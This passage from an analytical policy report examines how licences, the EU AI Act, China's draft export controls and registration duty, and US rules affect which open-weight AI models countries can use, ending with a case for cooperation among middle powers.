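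Whatever caused it, the policy could affect every country, since anyone who downloads a DeepSeek model gets the same file. But DeepSeek enforces it itself, and Yicai's report notes that nobody knows whether it will hold when safety conflicts with profit. The policy's lower tiers also depend on what competitors have published, so an L2 model would fall to L1 and need less scrutiny as soon as Moonshot released a stronger one.

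### Licences that exclude whole regions

Some developers have reacted to foreign rules by excluding the countries that made them. Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024 under terms that withhold rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people who live in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. They could still use the text-only models. Meta put the same restriction on Llama 4 in April 2025. Every Llama 4 model was multimodal, so the restriction applied to the whole family.

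Tencent went further. Its licence for HunyuanVideo, a video generator from December 2024, "does not apply in the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea". It also forbids users to display the model's output in those places, so under the licence a film-maker could make a clip in São Paulo but not show it in Berlin. Tencent used the same exclusion for some of its models that generate 3D objects.

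The dates and places of these exclusions suggest that developers were responding to more than the AI Act. The UK has no general AI law, and South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act a few weeks after Tencent released HunyuanVideo. Tencent's lawyers were probably also thinking about privacy, copyright and online safety. Meta announced in July 2024 that it would withhold multimodal models because European regulation was unpredictable, shortly after a dispute with data protection authorities over its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts. Developers might therefore still exclude a country that exempted open models from its AI law.

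Exclusion is also far from universal. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* notes that DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the permissive MIT licence, which has no territorial limit. Alibaba has released many Qwen models under a similar licence. Many European companies that could not use Llama 4 could therefore choose a Chinese model instead, which European lawmakers probably did not want.

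### Who pays when a developer excludes the EU

If a developer clearly excludes the EU market, a company that still builds the model into a product for that market becomes the model's provider. Without this rule, nobody would be responsible for the model.

Suppose a company in Lyon with 12 employees builds HunyuanVideo into an editing program. Under the AI Act, it then has to summarise training data that it has never seen and that Tencent has no duty to describe. Even if it complied with the Act, it would still be breaking Tencent's licence by using the model.

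The sensible choice is to use another model. In practice the rule mostly deters companies from using excluded models. The burden falls on small European companies, and Tencent bears none of it.

Meta's wording excludes European developers but lets European end users use products that contain the models. An American company can build a photo app on Llama 4 and sell it in France, but a French competitor can't lawfully build the same app. It is also doubtful whether Meta has ruled out use in the EU clearly enough to stop being the provider, since it expects Europeans to use the model inside other companies' products. If it hasn't, it remains responsible for the model.

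A small country would find it hard to improve on this. It could exempt local companies from responsibility for excluded models, but they would still have no licence to use them. It could punish developers for excluding it, but a developer that has already left the market would have little reason to care. The country's best protection is probably the supply of good models under permissive licences, which depends heavily on China.

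### What China's government decides

China can act before a developer uploads anything. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of banned and restricted technology exports (商务部, 2026). The proposed bans include AI that generates malicious code, and the proposed restrictions include AI that helps find software flaws, according to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). The commerce ministry says it wants to keep such tools away from people who might attack critical infrastructure.

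Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) gives three of the draft's thresholds for large models: more than 10^26 FLOP of computing, more than 2 trillion parameters, and abilities among the ten best in the world. Whatever a model's size, China would ban its export if it was trained on what the country classes as "core data" and restrict its export if it was trained on "important data". Yuyuan Tantian is affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, so its account is useful for learning what the government wants people to know but unreliable on the policy's faults.

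Kimi K3 shows how much depends on the way the thresholds combine. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, well over the limit. But with 104 billion in use for each token, it would need this many tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 104 × 10^9) ≈ 1.6 × 10^14

That is 160 trillion, about ten times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2. A new model of K3's size would need an export licence if exceeding one threshold is enough, but almost certainly would not if it has to exceed all three.

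How strictly China would treat a restricted model also depends on how it reaches foreign users:

| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Paid access through an API (a connection for other companies' software), website or app | Not a technology export |
| Small version that runs on the user's own device | Not a technology export |
| Technology that is already public | Outside the controls |
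| New open release | Needs a licence, which is close to automatic |
| Installation on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Needs a licence, which can be automatic |
| Other local installation abroad | Needs an ordinary licence |

The draft is therefore surprisingly lenient towards open weights. Because it exempts public technology, its controls would also not cover some of the models that worry other governments most. GLM-5.3, which can turn software fixes into working attacks, comes close to what the draft describes as a danger. But its weights were already public when EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) covered the proposal six days after it was published.

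One duty, in force since 16 October, requires exporters to register before they transfer the listed technologies abroad or license them for use there, even if an export was already under way. They must name the recipient, destination, purpose and expected price. The form suits a sale to one customer better than an open release, which is free and has no particular recipient or destination.

DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for both open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to Yuyuan Tantian. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) adds that MiniMax's registration covers some models it had not yet released. The Chinese government therefore learned of these models before their release, as the AI Office hopes to do through its own notification rule. These October reports do not mention Moonshot, which published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro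 in November.

Public comments closed on 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have published a final version by early December. The registration duty remains in force until the new list takes effect.

So far, China has made open releases a little more bureaucratic, but it has also created a way to stop them, because the government could end automatic licensing for the most capable models. It has at least considered going further. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that in July officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, the developer of GLM, about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models.

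### What the United States decides

The United States is currently less important for open weights because the best open-weight models are Chinese. That could change as Amazon, Nvidia and Reflection AI release stronger models. The US review framework of August 2026 exempts American open models, so a Canadian minister can't count on an American review to find problems in Amazon's next release.

An earlier American rule made a similar choice. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued export controls on advanced chips and on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a threshold that also appears in China's draft. The rule did not restrict published weights. It also limited how much computing power many developing countries could buy, and the US government had abandoned it by May.

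### Why the developer's own government has more power

Moonshot's managers and offices are in China, so the company will almost certainly obey if the Chinese government tells it not to publish a model. Nobody in any country will then get that model. If the EU tells Moonshot to withdraw a model, the company may comply, negotiate, ignore the order or make the model unavailable in Europe.

China also puts rules into force faster than the EU. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and could not enforce the Act's duties on model developers until August 2026. China's registration duty applied from the day the ministries announced it.

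An importing country therefore faces two opposite risks. China might continue to allow the release of a model that the country considers dangerous, or it might suddenly stop releases that the country's companies depend on. The country can keep the weights it already has, but it needs a supplier for newer models. Sharma thinks this dependence gives China more influence than any hidden feature in the weights.

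Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. If no better open model appeared for a year while closed models continued to improve, the best open model would be about 15 months behind. That lag would matter to a security team facing attackers with newer tools, though not much to an office that summarises letters.

### What has happened to the choice of models

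There is little evidence on local markets. Meta and Tencent withheld particular models from Europe, but most of the strongest open-weight models remained available there. Hugging Face's download figures don't show how many users of Chinese models would have preferred Llama. Reliable figures for compliance costs also seem to be missing, so it is hard to judge a developer's claim that European rules are too expensive.

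Uncertainty about export rules may deter companies more than the rules themselves. The founder of a Chinese start-up that sells to foreign businesses told Cailianshe (财联社) that before October, small companies had to guess what they could export and often held back to be safe. An analyst said many foreign customers had been waiting to see whether Chinese models met the export rules. Both expected the registrations to help sales, but people in the industry have a reason to sound confident, and two companies registering is weak evidence of a growing market.

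Pressure from larger countries can also change what a smaller country adopts. In 2025 Malaysia announced a national AI service that ran DeepSeek's model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Sharma recounts that Malaysia withdrew the announcement within a day, under pressure from the United States. Other developers in Southeast Asia have protected themselves by building regional models on both American and Chinese weights. This costs more than choosing one supplier, but a decision in Washington or Beijing can't stop all their work.

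To measure the effect of its rules, a government could keep a list of the leading open releases. For each one, it would record whether local companies may lawfully use it, how long after the first release they had to wait, and whether the developer gave a reason. Even if only 2 of 40 releases excluded the country, the loss would matter to local film companies if those 2 were the best video generators. The government would also need the same list for a similar country without the rules, because a developer may delay a release for reasons unrelated to law.

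### Whether several countries could do better together

Common rules can make compliance worthwhile when separate rules would not. Suppose six countries each bring a developer €500,000 a year, and meeting any one country's requirements costs €1 million. The developer will leave all six. If the countries agree on a single set of requirements and accept the same documents, the developer can spend €1 million to keep €3 million a year, and will probably stay.

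By the same calculation, cooperation between countries has limits. A developer that only gives its weights away may earn no revenue in any of six countries, and in that case the six together still have no commercial value to it.

The EU is already a test of how much it helps countries to regulate together. It has 27 members and about 450 million people, yet it has drawn little visible compliance from Chinese developers. Adding the UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia would bring in roughly 310 million more. Developers would find a market of 760 million people, many of them rich, harder to leave, but its governments still could not stop Moonshot from uploading a model in Beijing.

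Governments that belong to the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body based in Shanghai, may also hesitate to sign up to European conditions if they expect better access to Chinese technology by staying out. According to Xinhua's Chinese report, China plans to ease exports of technology they need for joint training and shared projects.

A group of middle powers would have a better chance if it asked for something developers could easily give. It could ask for a few weeks' access to each major model before publication, and offer in return to test it once on behalf of all members. DeepSeek's policy already provides for tests before release, so an outside test could fit into its timetable. The group could not veto a release, but its members' hospitals and security agencies would have some time to prepare. The arrangement would need the developer's consent and, for a Chinese model, most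 likely Beijing's.
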